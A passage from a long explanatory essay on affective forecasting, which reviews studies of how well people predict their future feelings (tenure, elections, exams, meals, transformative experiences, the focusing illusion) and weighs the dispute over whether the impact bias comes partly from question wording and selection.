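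These people made their forecasts after the wedding or the death, when they already knew something of what it was like, and they still misjudged how their satisfaction would change from there. The study can't show what couples expect before the wedding, when they would use a forecast to decide whether to marry.

People can also expect to adapt to something and then fail to. Weinstein (1982) interviewed people who lived beside a newly opened stretch of highway, 4 months after it opened and again a year later. Loewenstein and Schkade report these answers:

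| Reaction to the noise | After 4 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Not annoyed | 21% | 16% |
| Thought they would adjust in time | 44% | 26% |
| Thought they would not adjust | 30% | 52% |

The share of residents who were not annoyed by the traffic shrank, although the hopeful ones had expected to get used to it. By the second interview, half the residents had given up hope of adjusting. They had not said how long they thought it would take, so some may have adjusted later. But a resident who stayed because they expected to stop noticing the road soon would have underestimated its impact.

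Several prisoners in solitary confinement made the opposite mistake. They told Suedfeld and his colleagues that they had feared breaking down mentally or physically, or being unable to adjust, and that these fears had mostly proved unjustified. Many had found the first 72 hours very hard and the time after that tolerable. These accounts are recollections, and they come only from prisoners who agreed to talk. Still, no single rule about adaptation, such as "people always adapt more than they expect", covers both these prisoners and the people who overestimate their ability to get used to traffic.

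### When people expect too little

People underestimate some ordinary pleasures. In *The Invisible Benefits of Exercise*, Ruby, Dunn and colleagues (2011) asked people to predict how much they would enjoy a workout and then to rate how much they had enjoyed it. People enjoyed exercising more than they had expected, whether alone or in a group. Their predictions gave too much weight to the beginning of the workout, which is often the least pleasant part.

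Epley and Schroeder (2014), in *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the train, some to sit alone and some to do whatever they usually did. Those who talked to a stranger reported the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, who only imagined the three journeys, expected talking to a stranger to be the least pleasant.

The commuters' error would affect a choice more than many larger errors would, because they ranked the options in the wrong order. An assistant professor may greatly overestimate the joy of tenure, but getting it is still at least as good as not getting it, so the mistake gives no reason to turn it down. A commuter who chose a seat based on the mistaken forecast would have picked the less enjoyable journey and had no chance to discover the mistake. However, the experiment compared different people's predictions and reports, and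 it covered only one journey. Someone who had to make conversation every morning might feel differently after a week.

Plans that people had made themselves also turned out better than they expected. Christophe and Hansenne's participants chose events from their diaries, such as signing for a new house, having dinner with a mother-in-law, or breaking bad medical news to the family. On a scale from extremely bad to extremely good, they rated their feelings about half a point higher on average than they had predicted.

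Participants felt better than expected about both good and bad events, and the error was larger for the bad ones. They had overestimated how bad the bad events would feel, which is the familiar impact bias, but had underestimated how good the good events would feel. Because they answered within eight hours of the event, the study could not detect overestimates of how long a feeling would last, like those the assistant professors made.

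The direction of the error about pain seems to depend on how researchers measure it. Dental patients who rate their pain say it was less than they expected. But in Read and Loewenstein's experiment, people who had never felt the ice water accepted far more offers to put a hand in it than people who had, perhaps because they underestimated the pain. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) found something similar in childbirth. Most of the expectant women in his study wanted and intended to do without anaesthesia but changed their minds during labour, including women who had given birth before.

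Loewenstein and Schkade noticed that both studies suggesting that people underestimate pain looked at what people chose, while the dental studies used ratings. Dread may explain part of the difference. A nervous patient in the waiting room is already thinking about the drill and may imagine something worse than what happens, while a woman planning a birth months ahead, or a student reading an offer of $3, may be quite calm. The dental patients also felt rather little pain, whereas ice water and labour hurt a great deal.

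### Accurate forecasts and scattered errors

Patients can predict well how an illness or its treatment will feel. Loewenstein and Schkade describe a study by Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1993) of 66 people about to have radiotherapy for cancer of the larynx. The researchers described various conditions the patients might be in after four weeks of treatment and asked how good or bad each would be. At the end of the treatment, the patients described their actual condition and valued it, using both a rating scale and a time tradeoff, which asks how much remaining life a person would give up to be free of a condition. Their ratings were very close to their predictions.

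This test was somewhat narrow because the patients had to predict only how they would value a condition, not which condition they would end up in. They also described their own condition afterwards, and a patient who felt wretched might have described it as worse for that reason. The description and the value would then agree even if the patient had misjudged how the treatment would feel.

Rachman and Eyrl (1989) found that people with chronic headaches predicted the intensity of their next headaches fairly accurately. After a headache that was worse than expected, they raised their next forecast, and after a milder one they lowered it. Few people get to predict the same kind of event so often and find out so soon whether they were right.

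But practice does not guarantee accuracy. Some of the women who changed their minds about anaesthesia had already given birth, and Christophe and Hansenne cite an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) which found that familiarity with an event made no difference to accuracy. Quick and regular correction may have helped the headache sufferers, but people don't get that from an event they experience every few years.

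Participants in Kahneman and Snell's experiment ate a familiar food, yogurt or ice cream, on eight consecutive days. They could hardly predict how their own liking would change, although the ice cream eaters were right as a group that they would tire of it. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, found a similar contrast between group and individual forecasts outside the laboratory. Before a two-week study, 73 people in Konstanz, Germany, predicted how much they would enjoy their meals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then rated every meal and snack on a smartphone right after eating it, producing 2,898 ratings.

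Villinger and colleagues found that participants expected an average enjoyment of 79.9 and experienced 80.8, so as a group they were almost exactly right. But 30 of them enjoyed their food less than they had expected, and 43 enjoyed it more. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 15.8 points, ranging from 3.3 for the most accurate person to 40.6 for the least.

Those figures exaggerate how badly people forecast. The researchers compared each person's single prediction with every meal and averaged the sizes of the differences. Someone who correctly predicts an average of 80, then rates one meal 95 and another 65, would get an error of 15. Enjoyment also varied more from meal to meal among people who said they generally got less pleasure from food, which helps to explain why their errors were larger (22.3 points, against 10.7 for the keenest eaters).

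Real errors remain after allowing for this. The differences between each person's forecast and their average over the two weeks had a standard deviation of nearly 17 points, so forecasts were commonly 15 points too high or too low. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about 0.3 between what people expected and what they experienced. That is low for something the participants did nearly four times a day, but higher than the near-zero correlation for yogurt and ice cream, perhaps because predicting how much you enjoy food in general is easier than predicting how your taste for one food will change.

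### Experiences that change the person

Some philosophers think that certain experiences pose a more basic problem than guessing too high or too low. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot work out in advance what a life-changing experience would be worth to them by imagining it. Having a child is one of her main examples. Mathony and Messerli (2022) tested this argument against the research on forecasts in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*.

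Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it changes what they fundamentally care about. Having a child may be both. It may be the only way to learn what being a parent is like, and new parents often stop wanting some of the things that had mattered most to them.

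People facing a big decision would like to imagine living each possible future, judge how good it would be, and choose the best. Paul calls this cognitive modelling and thinks that choosing authentically involves it. A childless woman who tries it can't accurately imagine life as a parent, because she lacks the experience she would need. Even if she could, she would be judging that life by her present preferences, which becoming a parent would change. On Paul's view, she can't give that future a value, so she can't rank it against staying childless.

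A woman deciding whether to have a child could consult the statistics instead of trying to imagine being a parent. Paul takes the data to show that parents are less happy than comparable people without children, so someone who wanted the best experience and relied only on the data would not have a child. But she would be choosing based on other people's experiences, without any grasp of what the choice would be like for her. Paul doesn't regard this as an authentic way to decide.

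Mathony and Messerli reason that if Paul is right and the transformative nature of an experience interferes with imagining it, people should forecast their happiness less accurately for transformative experiences than for others. To test this, they sorted published forecasting studies by whether the event was transformative, counting a serious disease, for example, as transformative and a football match as not. They included only studies that measured happiness rather than particular emotions. Their meta-analysis found that people's forecasts tended to be wrong for both kinds of event, with no systematic difference in accuracy. They conclude that the transformative nature of an experience does not explain why it is hard to forecast.

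The result is a problem for Paul because it suggests that ordinary events are no easier to forecast than the ones Paul calls transformative. If inaccurate imagination rules out an authentic choice about having a child, it may also rule out an authentic choice about going to a football match. But the test assumes, as Mathony and Messerli acknowledge, that the two kinds of event don't differ systematically in any other way. A serious disease and a football match differ in how much they matter and how long they last, among other things. If any of these differences made the transformative events easier to forecast, it could hide any difficulty caused by their being transformative.

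The accuracy of a group's average prediction is also a poor guide to how well any one person can predict their own happiness. Childless people might correctly predict how happy parents are on average without knowing whether they themselves would be among the happier or less happy parents, which is what each of them wants to know. The people who rated their meals for Villinger and colleagues were in a similar position, so the problem isn't limited to transformative experiences such as becoming a parent.

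An accurate rating doesn't prove that the person imagined the experience correctly, either. Women who have never given birth rate the pain of labour much as mothers do, probably because they have heard how bad it is. Paul could accept that people sometimes accurately rate an experience they can't imagine, and still deny that they know what it will be like. To test that, researchers would need evidence of how people made their forecasts, as well as how accurate the forecasts were.

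Paul also holds that an experience can be worth having for what it reveals, even if it makes a person less happy. A couple might correctly predict that a baby will leave them tired and less cheerful for years, and have one anyway because they want to know what it is like to be parents. Happiness ratings would match their forecast but would not measure what they learned about being parents.

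## How much of the gap comes from question wording and selection?

The tenure study by Gilbert and colleagues compared how happy assistant professors predicted they would be in general with how happy former assistant professors said they were. The wording was much the same, but the two groups may have interpreted the question differently. Someone who has just imagined being denied tenure may say how they would feel about the denial, while someone who was denied it three years ago may say how their life is going. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that this mismatch makes the impact bias look larger than it is.

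### Happy in general, or happy about the result?

Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 American students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain to predict their happiness in the days after an Obama victory. A randomly chosen half predicted how happy they would feel "in general", and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about Obama being elected. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 for the general question and 7.50 for the specific one, and McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

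After the election, the gap between predicted and reported happiness depended heavily on the question's wording. Students who reported how happy they were in general showed the usual impact bias. McCain's supporters were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had expected, and Obama's supporters were 0.48 standard deviations less happy. Students who reported how happy they were about the result came close to their predictions. McCain's supporters were off by 0.05 standard deviations, and Obama's supporters were 0.17 standard deviations happier than expected.

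Predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result, but at only 0.30 with general happiness. The higher figure partly reflects the obvious difference between the two candidates' supporters. Students may also have based their answers on their political opinions, which rarely change in a month, without checking how they felt. Levine and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking students what emotion they were experiencing at that moment, but they couldn't be sure everyone complied.

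The researchers put the general question to 99 other students, this time about the next presidential election, and then asked how they had interpreted it. Three-quarters thought it asked how happy they would be when the result came to mind, and a quarter thought it asked how happy they would be for most of the day. Those thinking of the result predicted an average of 7.74, compared with 7.04 for those thinking of the whole day.

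Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent the misreading. Two weeks before an exam, some students answered the usual general question about the week after getting their grade. Others first answered two more questions, about how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Having just rated their feelings about the grade, they had less reason to think the general question asked for the same thing again. Of the 181 students, 140 got a lower grade than they had expected. Their average ratings, from 1 to 9, were:

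| What students rated | Happiness expected | Happiness reported |
|---|---|---|
| General happiness, usual question | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| General happiness, after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Happiness about the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The extra questions cut the average error about general happiness by two-thirds. Students were also nearly right on average about how they would feel about the grade itself.

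But misreading doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. In a further experiment with 163 students, 63% took the general question to be about moments when they thought of the grade, and adding the extra questions reduced that share to 39%. Students' predicted happiness after a disappointing grade rose from 3.48 to 4.94. Yet the change in how students said they read the question statistically accounted for only about a tenth of that rise. People may not reliably report how they read a question, so the true share could be larger. The extra questions may also have made students think about how much one grade would affect their week.

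### The dispute over 84 studies

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 published studies with 9,870 participants and found that people overestimated the strength of their feelings by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. They then sorted the studies by whether participants reported their feelings in general or about the event, and by whether participants reported them immediately or later. Timing matters because someone who has just won a game is probably still thinking about it, however a researcher words the question.

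Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected to how Levine and colleagues had chosen and sorted the studies, and they recalculated some of the averages. The figures in the table are in standard deviations, and positive ones mean that people overestimated their feelings.

| How participants reported their feelings | Studies | Levine and colleagues' average | 95% confidence interval | Wilson and Gilbert's average |
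|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 50 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 | – |
| In general, immediately | 20 | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 | – |
| About the event, after a delay | 7 | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | 7 | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 | 0.50, or 0.35 without disputed studies |

The top row contains much of the best-known evidence for the impact bias, including the studies of tenure, break-ups, HIV tests and kidney transplants.

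Wilson and Gilbert wrote that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that directly contradicted them. In *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that they had published their selection criteria and applied them to every study. They said Wilson and Gilbert had picked further studies without stating any criteria.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had counted any pause, even two minutes or a couple of filler questions. Wilson and Gilbert thought this absurd, since a person is surely still thinking about an event two minutes later. Levine and colleagues tested the point with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, and averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read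 the article and rated their feelings at different times:

| When readers rated their feelings | How bad they felt |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.33 |
| After two filler questions | 3.41 |
| After a two-minute neutral video | 2.93 |

So even a short pause can create most of an apparent bias. But Levine and colleagues only asked people to predict how they would feel after reading the article, so the experiment can't show whether people would have foreseen how quickly the feeling faded. The difference of 0.59 between the prediction and the immediate rating wasn't statistically significant, but with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small bias.

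Some of the 84 studies included conditions that researchers designed to weaken or reverse the bias, and Levine and colleagues averaged these with the rest. When Wilson and Gilbert removed them, the average for delayed questions about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and became clearly different from zero. Levine and colleagues replied that seven studies were too few for the test to be stable. They also pointed out that delayed questions about general feelings still produced the largest errors.

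Wilson and Gilbert also recoded some results, including those of Wirtz and colleagues, whose students had expected both more pleasure and more negative emotion on spring break than they reported during it. Levine and colleagues had treated the holiday as a good event, so the two errors cancelled out and the study showed no bias. Wilson and Gilbert counted both as overestimates. Either choice makes sense, depending on whether the question is how good the students expected to feel overall or how strongly they expected to feel. Because only seven studies measured immediate feelings about an event, a few such choices can move the average from zero to a moderate bias.

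After this exchange, Levine and colleagues still held that people predict the strength of their feelings about an event fairly well, while Wilson and Gilbert held that people overestimate strength as well as duration. But Levine and colleagues agreed that people overestimate how much events affect their general happiness. They said their meta-analysis couldn't show why general questions produce larger errors, and relied on their own experiments to explain this.

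The two sides also disagreed about why people misread the general question. Wilson and Gilbert attributed it to the focusing illusion, the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is attending to. Someone who expects an election to dominate their week might read a question about that week as a question about the election. Levine and colleagues replied that students who rated the election as more important were hardly more likely to misread the question (a correlation of 0.10), and that the extra questions about the exam didn't make students expect to think about their grade any less. These are fairly weak tests, because importance is only a rough measure of how much someone expects an event to affect them.

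People make the largest errors when predicting their general feelings some time after an event, and this finding holds after all of Wilson and Gilbert's corrections. The claim that they make almost no error when predicting their feelings towards the event is much less certain, because it is based on 14 studies and a few experiments with students.

### Strength, frequency and mood

A supporter of a losing candidate might correctly predict how bad the thought of the result will feel, but expect to think about it all day and only think about it twice. They would be right about the height of Edgeworth's curve but overestimate the area under it. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, tested whether forecasts go wrong in this way by asking separately how strongly people would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way, and what would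 happen to their overall mood. They also asked the usual question about feelings in general.

They followed 643 students who were waiting for an exam grade and 706 Americans who clearly preferred one outcome of the 2016 presidential election. The students reported their feelings two days after getting their grade. The election group reported theirs in the week of the election and again three weeks later. Because the rating scales differed in length, the table gives the average overestimate as a percentage of each scale's full range.

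| What people predicted | Exam | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of feeling about the event | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Frequency of that feeling | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Mood | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Feelings "in general" | 25.3% | 20.3% |

In both studies, people predicted the strength of the feeling most accurately, though the students still overestimated it slightly. People expected to have the feeling considerably more often than they did. In the election study, they overestimated how much of the day they would report feeling happy, or angry and scared, by about 8 percentage points for the first week and about 18 points for three weeks after the election.

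These results give a rough estimate of how much of the usual gap comes from wording. If everyone had taken the general question to be about their mood, the last two rows should be similar. In the exam study, the error about mood was only about a quarter of the error for the general question, which suggests that wording produced most of the gap. In the election study, it was about three-fifths, so wording would explain less than half. But the two studies asked about mood differently. Students judged how much the grade had affected their mood, which is hard to know, while participants in the election study estimated how much of the day they had spent in each mood. Still, people overestimated the effect on their mood even when Lench and colleagues asked about it directly, so misreading the question can't account for the whole impact bias.

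Levine and colleagues argue that the strength of a feeling is often what matters for a decision. They describe a study in which people's day-to-day feelings a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001 were much the same as before, yet they felt intensely anxious, sad and angry about the attacks. Precautions against another attack could therefore still be worthwhile. But someone who takes a job for the pride of a grand title needs to know how often they will think about the title as well as how good the thought will feel.

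### Which emotion, and whose forecast?

Asking whether people feel good or bad can hide errors about particular emotions. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) describes a study in which people running a race overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would be and underestimated how proud and confident they would be. But they predicted fairly accurately how pleasant they would find the race overall.

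Most of the recent studies that Patel and Urry reviewed measured several emotions but then averaged them into one positive and one negative score. Few looked at quiet emotions such as calm or boredom. Patel and Urry could think of reasons why people might predict particular emotions better or worse than general pleasantness, but concluded that nobody yet knew whether accuracy differs.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, measured some of these quieter feelings. Each evening for a week, 209 people in Australia predicted how they would feel the next day. They also rated their current feelings nine times a day and, each evening, how they had felt that day, all on scales from 0 to 100. They overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would be, but not how relaxed or peaceful.

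As with Kent's dental patients, the participants' predictions matched their memories better than what they felt at the time. On average, they expected negative feelings of 29.5 and remembered 29.5 in the evening, but reported 23.7 during the day. Their forecasts for the whole week were less accurate. At the start, they expected negative feelings of 39.7, which was 16 points more than they reported from moment to moment.

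Participants could also tell to some extent which days would be better, but they expected larger differences than they felt. When someone predicted 10 points more positive feeling for the next day than they usually predicted, they felt only about 2.6 points better than usual that day.

Participants' age may matter too. *Divergent directions of bias* (2026) compared younger and older adults' predictions of how they would react to particular events and pictures, and reported that the two groups erred in different directions.

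According to the Association for Psychological Science, Mathieu and Gosling's reanalysis of relative accuracy used only studies in which the same people predicted and later reported their feelings about the same event. Levine and colleagues give the reanalysis's average correlation between predicted and reported feelings as 0.28. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, then when two people make different predictions, the one who expects to feel better actually feels better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A clinic could use these predictions to help decide whom to support first, but it would often choose the wrong person.

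A better-worded question doesn't necessarily make individual forecasts much more accurate. When students in the 2012 exam experiment predicted how they would feel about their grade, the average error fell almost to zero, but the correlation between predicted and actual feelings was only 0.31. One reason is that "lower than expected" covered everything from just missing a B to failing, and students made a single prediction for that whole range.

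### Disappointment without bias

Selection can also make forecasts look worse than they are. Loewenstein and Schkade suspected that researchers mostly study events where they expect to find errors. Patel and Urry report that 66% of the articles covered by two meta-analyses had titles that focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure". Levine and colleagues checked for unpublished studies that showed no effect and found no sign of them. But this kind of check can't detect accurate forecasts that researchers never studied.

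Choosing between options is also a form of selection. Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, described how choosing can lead to disappointment even when people's forecasts are right on average. The option someone chooses tends to be one they have overestimated, because overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it.

Suppose a traveller is choosing between the coast, the mountains and a city, and would enjoy each at 60 out of 100. Their forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. They might predict 52 for the coast, 63 for the mountains and 71 for the city. They book the city and enjoy it at 60, which is 11 points less than they predicted.

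Since the holidays are equally good, the traveller always picks the one with the largest error. For three normal errors with standard deviation σ,

expected error of the chosen option = 3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

With σ = 10, the traveller overestimates the chosen holiday by about 8.5 points on average. The forecast for that holiday is too high unless all three forecasts are too low, which happens one time in eight. The traveller also underestimates each of the two rejected holidays by about 4.2 points on average. The choice doesn't reduce the traveller's enjoyment, because all three holidays would have been equally enjoyable.

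The expected overestimate grows with the number of equally good options, from 5.6 points for two to 15.4 for ten. It shrinks when one option is clearly better. With two options, if the traveller would enjoy the coast 20 points more than the mountains, the expected overestimate falls from 5.6 points to about 2, because the coast usually gets the higher forecast even when it isn't overestimated. A traveller who knew how unreliable their forecasts were could also avoid the disappointment by lowering unusually high forecasts towards how enjoyable similar holidays had been.

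Postdecision surprise could affect any study that follows people into something they chose because they expected to enjoy it. Examples include the studies of tourists and cyclists who slightly overestimated how much they would enjoy their trips, and of recently married people who overestimated their later satisfaction. It could help explain why the students in Wirtz and colleagues' study expected too much pleasure from spring break, but not why they also expected too much negative emotion. It also can't explain why people enjoy exercise more than they expect, since choosing to exercise should tend to produce the opposite error.

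Selection can't explain errors about outcomes that people don't choose, such as election results, exam grades or HIV test results. It also doesn't apply when researchers decide what each participant will experience, as Kahneman and Snell did with yogurt and ice cream.

The tenure study is harder to classify. Nobody chooses to be denied tenure, but assistant professors did choose an academic career over others. People who overestimate academic life and underestimate the alternatives are more likely to make that choice. Assistant professors might therefore be too pessimistic about leaving, even if people judge both kinds of career correctly on average.

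Selection can also make people look too pessimistic. In a second study by Moeck and colleagues, 69 people named the event they expected to be most unpleasant each day, predicted how it would make them feel, and rated it in the evening. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. The event a person expects to be worst is likely to be one whose unpleasantness they have overestimated, so selection alone could produce errors this small. Researchers could test this by asking participants to also predict and rate another event picked at random from the same day.

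## Why do people expect events to matter more than they do?

Question wording and selection explain only part of the gap between predicted and experienced happiness. Loewenstein and Schkade trace forecast errors to mistaken or misapplied theories of happiness, to differences between what people notice when they predict and what they notice later, and to difficulty imagining visceral states such as hunger and pain. This difficulty often leads people to expect too little, so it is unlikely to explain why they expect an election or a lost job to matter more than it does. Mistaken theories or misplaced attention could explain it, but it is hard to tell which is responsible.

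### Forecasting from a theory

Someone who has never lived abroad can't remember how it felt, so they have to predict how it would feel from their beliefs about what makes people happy, which Loewenstein and Schkade call intuitive theories. These include beliefs about which activities are enjoyable, how repetition changes a taste, and how moods rise and fall over a month or a year.

People rely on these theories even when they remember their own past. In a study by McFarland and colleagues that Loewenstein and Schkade cite, women's memories of their menstrual pain matched their beliefs about such pain better than they matched the ratings in their diaries. So a wrong theory can survive years of experience, because people partly use it to reconstruct that experience.

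Researchers disagree about what makes people happy, so they can't easily judge whether other people's theories are right. Snell, Gibbs and Varey (1995) tried to avoid this problem by asking people only about processes that the researchers considered uncontroversial. Loewenstein and Schkade report that people knew about classical conditioning, in which something becomes pleasant or unpleasant by association, and the Weber–Fechner law, which implies that an addition is less noticeable when there is already a lot. But people did not know about mere exposure, in which they come to like something because they encounter it often. This could explain why Kahneman and Snell's participants didn't foresee that they would grow to like plain yogurt more.

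People can also apply a correct theory where it doesn't hold. Simonson (1990) had some students choose snacks for three weekly classes at once, while others chose each snack on the day. Those who chose in advance picked much more variety. People rightly believe that they will tire of a snack if they eat it repeatedly, but a week is long enough for the boredom to wear off. Read and Loewenstein reduced the difference by first asking students which three snacks they would choose to eat in one sitting. The students seem to have known that the interval mattered but needed a reminder to consider it.

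This explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any error. A researcher can say that the yogurt eaters lacked a theory, that the students overapplied one, and that people who wrongly expect to get used to traffic noise missed an exception. A proper test would find out what people believe before seeing what they predict, and few researchers have done this.

The theories people state about what makes them happy may not be the ones they use. Loewenstein asked visitors at Pittsburgh airport to divide 100 points among things that might make people happy. On average, they gave 37 to family life, 26 to a satisfying job, 22 to friends and only 15 to a high income. Loewenstein and Schkade found this hard to reconcile with how much effort people put into earning more.

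### How reactions fade

To forecast how a lasting change will feel, a person needs some idea of hedonic adaptation, which happens in several ways. Attention moves on, so a paralysed person spends much of the day thinking about ordinary things such as lunch or gossip. The standard of comparison can also shift. In Loewenstein and Schkade's example, a healthy 65-year-old compares a painful medical procedure with normal life and is horrified. Ten years later, already frail and often in hospital, the same person may see it as just another unpleasant event. People also change how they live, by taking up new hobbies or making new friends.

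People come to terms with bad outcomes partly by reinterpreting them. A rejected applicant decides the interviewer was a fool, and someone whose partner has left decides the two of them were never well suited. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits of mind the psychological immune system. They think it works best when people don't notice it, because someone who realises they are making excuses can no longer believe them. They also think a setback has to hurt enough to trigger it. This may help explain why intense feelings tend to fade faster than mild ones, a finding the Happier Lives Institute mentions.

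Hope of recovery may get in the way of adaptation. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. The colostomy was reversible for some patients and permanent for others. According to the Happier Lives Institute, patients with reversible colostomies were less satisfied with their lives than those with permanent ones, despite their better prospects. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since surgeons don't decide at random whose colostomy will be permanent.

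### Failing to foresee one's own excuses

Gilbert and colleagues proposed that people forecast badly partly because of immune neglect, which means they fail to foresee how much they will explain away or come to terms with a bad outcome. If so, people should expect a setback to hurt just as much whether it is easy or hard to explain away. The researchers tested this prediction in three laboratory experiments.

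In the first experiment, students read descriptions of three personality types, one mundane and two flattering. Some then received false feedback that assigned them all to the mundane type. The experimenter told half of them that a computer program had made the classification, and the other half that two experienced clinicians had discussed their answers and agreed on it. Five minutes later, these students rated their happiness. Other students only predicted how they would feel five minutes after such a result.

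The table gives average happiness, on a scale of 1 to 7, for students who thought highly of themselves. The researchers expected the result to hurt these students most.

| | Computer's verdict | Clinicians' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness expected | 3.40 (5 students) | 4.36 (11 students) |
| Happiness reported | 5.31 (13 students) | 3.80 (5 students) |

Students felt better after criticism from the computer than after criticism from the clinicians, but those making predictions did not expect this. They expected to feel worse after the computer's criticism, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The usual overestimate of distress appeared only when the criticism was easy to dismiss, as immune neglect predicts. But two of the four averages come from five students each, and the difference between 5.31 and 3.80 was barely significant.

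In the second experiment, women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen. In one version nobody was at fault, and in the other the parents had bought the playpen for a dollar at a garage sale and the babysitter had left the baby alone for an hour. Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that readers comfort themselves by finding someone to blame. On a nine-point scale, women who had read only a summary expected their fear and worry to rise by 2.4 points if nobody was to blame and by 2.2 points if somebody was. The actual increases were 1.3 and 0.1. But in the version with careless adults, the baby also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, which may have made readers less upset regardless of who was to blame.

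The third experiment measured feelings twice. Women interviewed for a job that paid $25, and all of them were turned down. For some, one business student decided, using questions that had little to do with the job. For others, three business students had to agree, and the questions were clearly relevant. The table shows how much the women's happiness changed from the start of the session, on a ten-point scale.

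| | Expected change | Actual change, women who had predicted | Actual change, women who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, one judge | −2.10 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| At once, three judges | −2.11 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| Ten minutes later, one judge | −1.90 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Ten minutes later, three judges | −2.00 | −1.26 | −0.84 |

The women expected to feel almost equally bad whether one judge or three rejected them. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected by one judge were back to normal, while those rejected by three were still less happy than at the start.

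But immune neglect doesn't seem to account for most of the error in this experiment. The women had expected to lose about two points of happiness immediately, but they lost less than one. Gilbert and colleagues had assumed that the psychological immune system would not yet have had time to work. Unless people can explain away a rejection within moments, most of the error came from overestimating how much it would hurt at first.

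Immune neglect can't explain why people overestimate how happy they will be after good events, because people have no reason to explain good news away. It does fit the finding by Gilbert and colleagues that people overestimate the effects of bad events far more consistently than those of good ones. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may also arise because losing a partner or a job is a bigger event than gaining one.

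### Would you be happier in California?

The focusing illusion could distort forecasts of both good and bad events. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman tested whether the illusion affects beliefs about life in another region. Someone who imagines moving to Los Angeles thinks about the sunshine, but someone who lives there thinks about exams, money and friends.

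David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. About half rated their satisfaction with their own lives on a scale from −5 to +5. The rest rated how satisfied a student with their own values and interests would be at one of the other universities. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjusting for differences such as ethnicity.

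| Satisfaction with | Reported gap | Gap expected by Midwesterners | Gap expected by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate overall | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in California and the Midwest both expected life to be better in California, but the Californians were no more satisfied with their lives than the Midwesterners. With about 1,100 students rating their own lives, the study could have missed a true difference of about 0.2, but probably not one of 0.6.

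The Midwesterners rated their winters four points lower than the Californians rated theirs, so they had not simply got used to the cold. Yet their dislike of the weather barely affected how satisfied they were with life as a whole. This is easier to explain by where people direct their attention than by adaptation.

Schkade and Kahneman found other signs of focusing. Students rated climate as more important for a student in the other region than for one in their own (3.28 against 3.06 out of 5). The expected advantage of California was no longer significant once the researchers statistically controlled for expected satisfaction with the overall climate, or for cultural opportunities instead.

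Still, the difference in importance is small, and students with a favorable view of California in general might have rated everything there higher. They also expected better job prospects there, although students in California rated their own prospects no higher. Schkade and Kahneman accept that such a halo effect may have influenced some of the ratings.

Students also choose where to study. Those who hate snow may avoid Michigan, so the equal averages don't prove that a particular student would be equally happy in either place. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) avoided this problem by studying students whose university was about to assign them to dormitories at random. As the Happier Lives Institute describes the study, the dormitories differed a lot physically but not much socially. Students expected the physical features to affect their happiness more. When researchers asked them directly,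 however, they said that social features were more important, so they apparently knew what mattered but overlooked it when comparing dormitories.

Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students how people with paraplegia spend their time and how they feel. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated that people with the condition are in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% and 53%. People who know someone with paraplegia have seen them eat, joke and argue about politics, so they can think about more than the wheelchair. But they may also have learned that people adapt, so the study can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of beliefs about adaptation.

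### Reminding people of the rest of their lives

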